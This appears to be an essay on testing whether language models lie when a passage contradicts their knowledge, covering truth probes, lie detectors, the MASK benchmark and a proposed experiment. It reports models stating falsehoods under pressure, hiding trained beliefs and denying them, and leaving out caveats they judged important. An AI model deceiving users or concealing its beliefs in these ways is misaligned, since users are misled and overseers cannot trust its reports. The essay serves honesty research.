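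Orgad, Toker and colleagues looked for such a signal in 2024, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes on small models of the time to predict whether an answer was right. The signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself. Sometimes a probe could pick the correct answer from a model's samples even though the model usually wrote a wrong one. But probes trained on one dataset often failed on others, and the researchers concluded that the models had no universal signal of truth.

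### What lie detectors detect

Later work has tested whether probes for truth and deception track what a model takes to be true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer nearly 1,500 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts. One character, a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer," had to say whether the Earth orbits the Sun once a year. Half of the resulting 8,916 answers are true and half are false.

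A probe could identify the false answers from the character's instructions alone, so the researchers also placed true and false answers under the same instructions. Many of the eight existing probes they tested then failed to separate the two.

To find out why, they built tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Another test uses earlier examples to make false answers more probable than true ones. In a third, the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with the instructions, passed all three.

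These failures matter for knowledge conflicts because a probe that tracks obedience or probability would classify the false answer "Taiwan" as honest. The model is following a prompt that supplies the passage as the source, and "Taiwan" is often its most probable answer. The new probe might do better, but von Klinski and colleagues tested it on characters and simple facts, not on contradicting passages.

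A second difficulty is establishing that a model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to hide something and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. One model takes the user to be a woman and uses feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French, but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

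On models that had only been told to lie, the detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, two earlier detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, which is about chance, and the institute's own probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the models were selected for having beliefs that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold for a well-known deception probe. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest answers, the corrected probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive ones, down from at least 96%.

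The researchers acknowledge a circularity in their method, since verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Anyone testing a detector can therefore use only lies they can already expose another way. At least for now, the results rule out treating a probe's output as proof of what a model believes, but they don't show whether the models had beliefs that the probes missed.

### Knowledge that a model lacks or fails to express

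Many researchers attribute hallucination to poor knowledge or calibration. A model that never learned a fact cannot be concealing it, and if its training rewarded guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, it will guess. On this view, the remedy is better information or a better estimate of confidence. Others think that in some hallucinations the model has learned the right answer but fails to give it. They can cite models that judge statements more accurately than they produce them, and results like Orgad's.

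Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried to separate the two kinds of error. They repeated questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly from memory, varying the wording, instructions and decoding settings without adding information. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, they called it a confabulation, unless the model expressed uncertainty at least once. The table shows how the wrong answers divided with about ten rewordings of each question.

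| Instructions | Right at least once | Never right, always confident | Never right, uncertain at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One version invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The 62% is weaker evidence than it looks that models often fail to say what they know, because a single right answer is enough to put a question in this group, and a model can get one by luck. A model that knows nothing but has a 5% chance of guessing right each time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). On a typical question in the group, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of these questions therefore probably belong with the errors caused by missing knowledge.

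Other results suggest the division is still useful. Detection methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, which fits the idea that the models lacked the facts.

Even a model with a genuine semantic illusion isn't necessarily being dishonest. The term comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. They fail to use what they know, but they aren't lying. Similarly, if a model answers a reworded question correctly, that doesn't show that it represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

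Inviting models to say "I don't know" gives more direct evidence of whether they could report their uncertainty. With that option, the models expressed doubt at least once on 32 of every 36 questions that they never got right. Counting one expression of doubt among many attempts is generous, but the change in responses shows that a test can miss much of this doubt if it allows only answers.

Most research on hallucination has not distinguished it from expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as confident error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should make this distinction, but only four said their own work had.

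How well a model can report its beliefs also depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then checks how much a single stated probability can predict. For the best models, the stated probability accounts for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. For weak models, it is a much poorer summary of the belief, and their actions are less consistent with any belief. The small open models in most of the Edinburgh experiments are poor subjects for a study of honesty because their beliefs are harder to establish.

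### Answering on behalf of the passage

If a user asks what a passage says about the First World War, and the passage says "Taiwan", then "Taiwan" is the correct and honest answer, whatever the model remembers. NQ-Swap's prompts do not specify whether the question is about the passage or about history, but a passage followed by a question looks a lot like a reading test.

Jeripity Venkata's experiments suggest that recent models often interpret their task as answering from the document. By default, GPT-5.5 nearly always followed a sentence that contradicted its remembered answer, but it rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge. It evidently could have given the remembered answer in most cases. But the instruction's effect also suggests that GPT-5.5 had been answering from the document because it took that to be the task.

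Researchers disagree about whether answers given in a role can be lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because a false claim can harm users whatever the reason for it. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false at the time, and note that role-play may lead a model to sincerely believe something false. The answer "Taiwan" could therefore be a lie under the broader definition and an honest mistake under the narrower one.

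The usual scoring makes it harder to tell whether these results are evidence about honesty. A model might answer, "Germany, although the passage says Taiwan", which is a very honest reply. Exact match would count this as neither answer, and a scorer that accepts any output containing the expected words would count it as following the passage. Most of the knowledge-conflict tests don't invite or credit such replies. *Cited but Unused* found that Qwen2.5-14B sometimes objects anyway, as some models do, so ignoring these replies discards some of the best evidence of honesty.

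### Comparing statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it is not pressured to say otherwise.

Each of the 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the tested model a reason to state something false, for example in a press release. In separate conversations, the researchers ask for the fact neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. A language model then identifies which version of the fact each reply asserts. If the tested model's answer under pressure differs from the belief shown in its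 neutral replies, it has lied. If that belief is false but the answer under pressure matches it, the model is wrong but honest.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its honesty. Among the ten models in the main table of *The MASK Benchmark*, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). In a post about the paper, the researchers say other versions of the metric gave weaker correlations, so they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

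The benchmark's honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), so a model gets full credit for evasive replies and for having no consistent belief. No model in the comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73 came from evasion or missing beliefs. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, such replies make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total across models.

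The benchmark also builds the intent to deceive into its scenarios and doesn't check for it. About an eighth of the items in the leaderboard's private set ask the model to write disinformation. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) classes such requests under harmlessness, because the model isn't deceiving a user who asked for the falsehood.

As a check, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been a lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels but is weaker evidence of what GPT-4o represented when it made the statement, because a different model could read the same conversation and recognise the same falsehood. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments that ask a model partway through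 a guessing game which secret word it chose. The model may choose the word only when asked, so its reply does not necessarily reveal an earlier choice.

MASK deliberately leaves out prompts that present new evidence, because they might change what the model believes. This is its most important limitation for studying knowledge conflicts, since an NQ-Swap passage is that kind of evidence. In another group of MASK items, the prompt supplies private facts and encourages the model to tell the user something different. These items rely on the assumption that the model believes the supplied facts, but whether the model believes what it is given is the question at issue when a passage contradicts its memory.

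### MASK scores of newer models

Some newer models score much higher. The best result on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 96.28, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.33, compared with 60.07 for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven more recent models. Most fit the earlier pattern, in which more computing power brought accuracy but not honesty, but two were clearly more honest than that pattern predicted.

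Progress has not been steady. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a lower honesty rate for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When steered by a system prompt, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but classed the requests as "low-harm".

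These cases meet the conditions of the argument for dishonesty better than any result on NQ-Swap. The model identifies the truth in its neutral answers and its reasoning, but asserts something else. It may still treat the output as a performance, so the degree of dishonesty depends on whether the reader would know it was one. In Anthropic's broader automated audit, the same model was somewhat more honest than its predecessors and less likely to misrepresent files or earlier messages. A model can therefore become more faithful to its input and also more likely to write falsehoods when asked.

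MASK measures only false statements, but a model that ignores a conflict may also mislead by omission. Anthropic looked for omissions with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The tool found cases where the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out, which is similar to noticing that a passage is wrong and not mentioning it. These cases came from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. However, the translations are a model's interpretation of the activations, and the report does not give the frequency of such cases.

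### What a test of honesty in knowledge conflicts would need

A suitable experiment would measure the model's belief twice. Before showing the passage, researchers would ask the model each question in several wordings and keep only those it answers consistently. After showing it, they would ask in a separate conversation what the model now thinks is true. Without the second measurement, they couldn't tell whether the model was hiding its belief or had been persuaded by the passage. The table applies this to a model that answered "Germany" before reading the altered passage.

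| Belief after reading | Answer to the user | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | "Taiwan" | Honest but wrong |
| Germany | "Germany" | Honest |
| Germany | "The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany" | Honest, and more informative |
| Germany | "Taiwan", with no comment | Possibly dishonest |
| No consistent answer | "Taiwan" | No clear belief to contradict |

To rule out role-taking, a test would have to ask explicitly about history, with a control that asks what the passage says. It would also have to invite the model to point out errors and score those replies separately. It would need genuine passages too, because otherwise a model could score well by objecting to everything.

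An unexplained answer of "Taiwan" could still be a reading error. To test this, researchers could give the model a motive to answer dishonestly, such as by telling it that the client wrote the document and dislikes corrections, and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then answered "Taiwan" more often while its neutral answer stayed "Germany", dishonesty would be a much better explanation than confusion.

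Choices can provide a further check on stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) starts from the principle that a truthful report should contain everything the agent knows that is relevant to its decision. Researchers who know the reported probability should therefore learn nothing more about the facts from the agent's choice. Suppose that a model reports a 30% chance that a passage is right for each of 100 passages, then relies on 50 of them and rejects the rest. If 45% of the passages it relied on are right but only 15% of those it rejected, its reports are accurate on average but leave out information reflected in its choices. The model might be concealing this information or unable to put it into words, so the comparison with and without a motive would still matter.

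If the experiment also used probes, whether an answer is true would have to vary independently of whether it follows the prompt and how probable it is. Researchers would ask for the passage's answer in some prompts and the true answer in others, and they would include some passages that correct the model's mistakes instead of contradicting its knowledge. The rest of the experiment needs only prompts and replies, so researchers could run it on commercial models whose activations they can't read.
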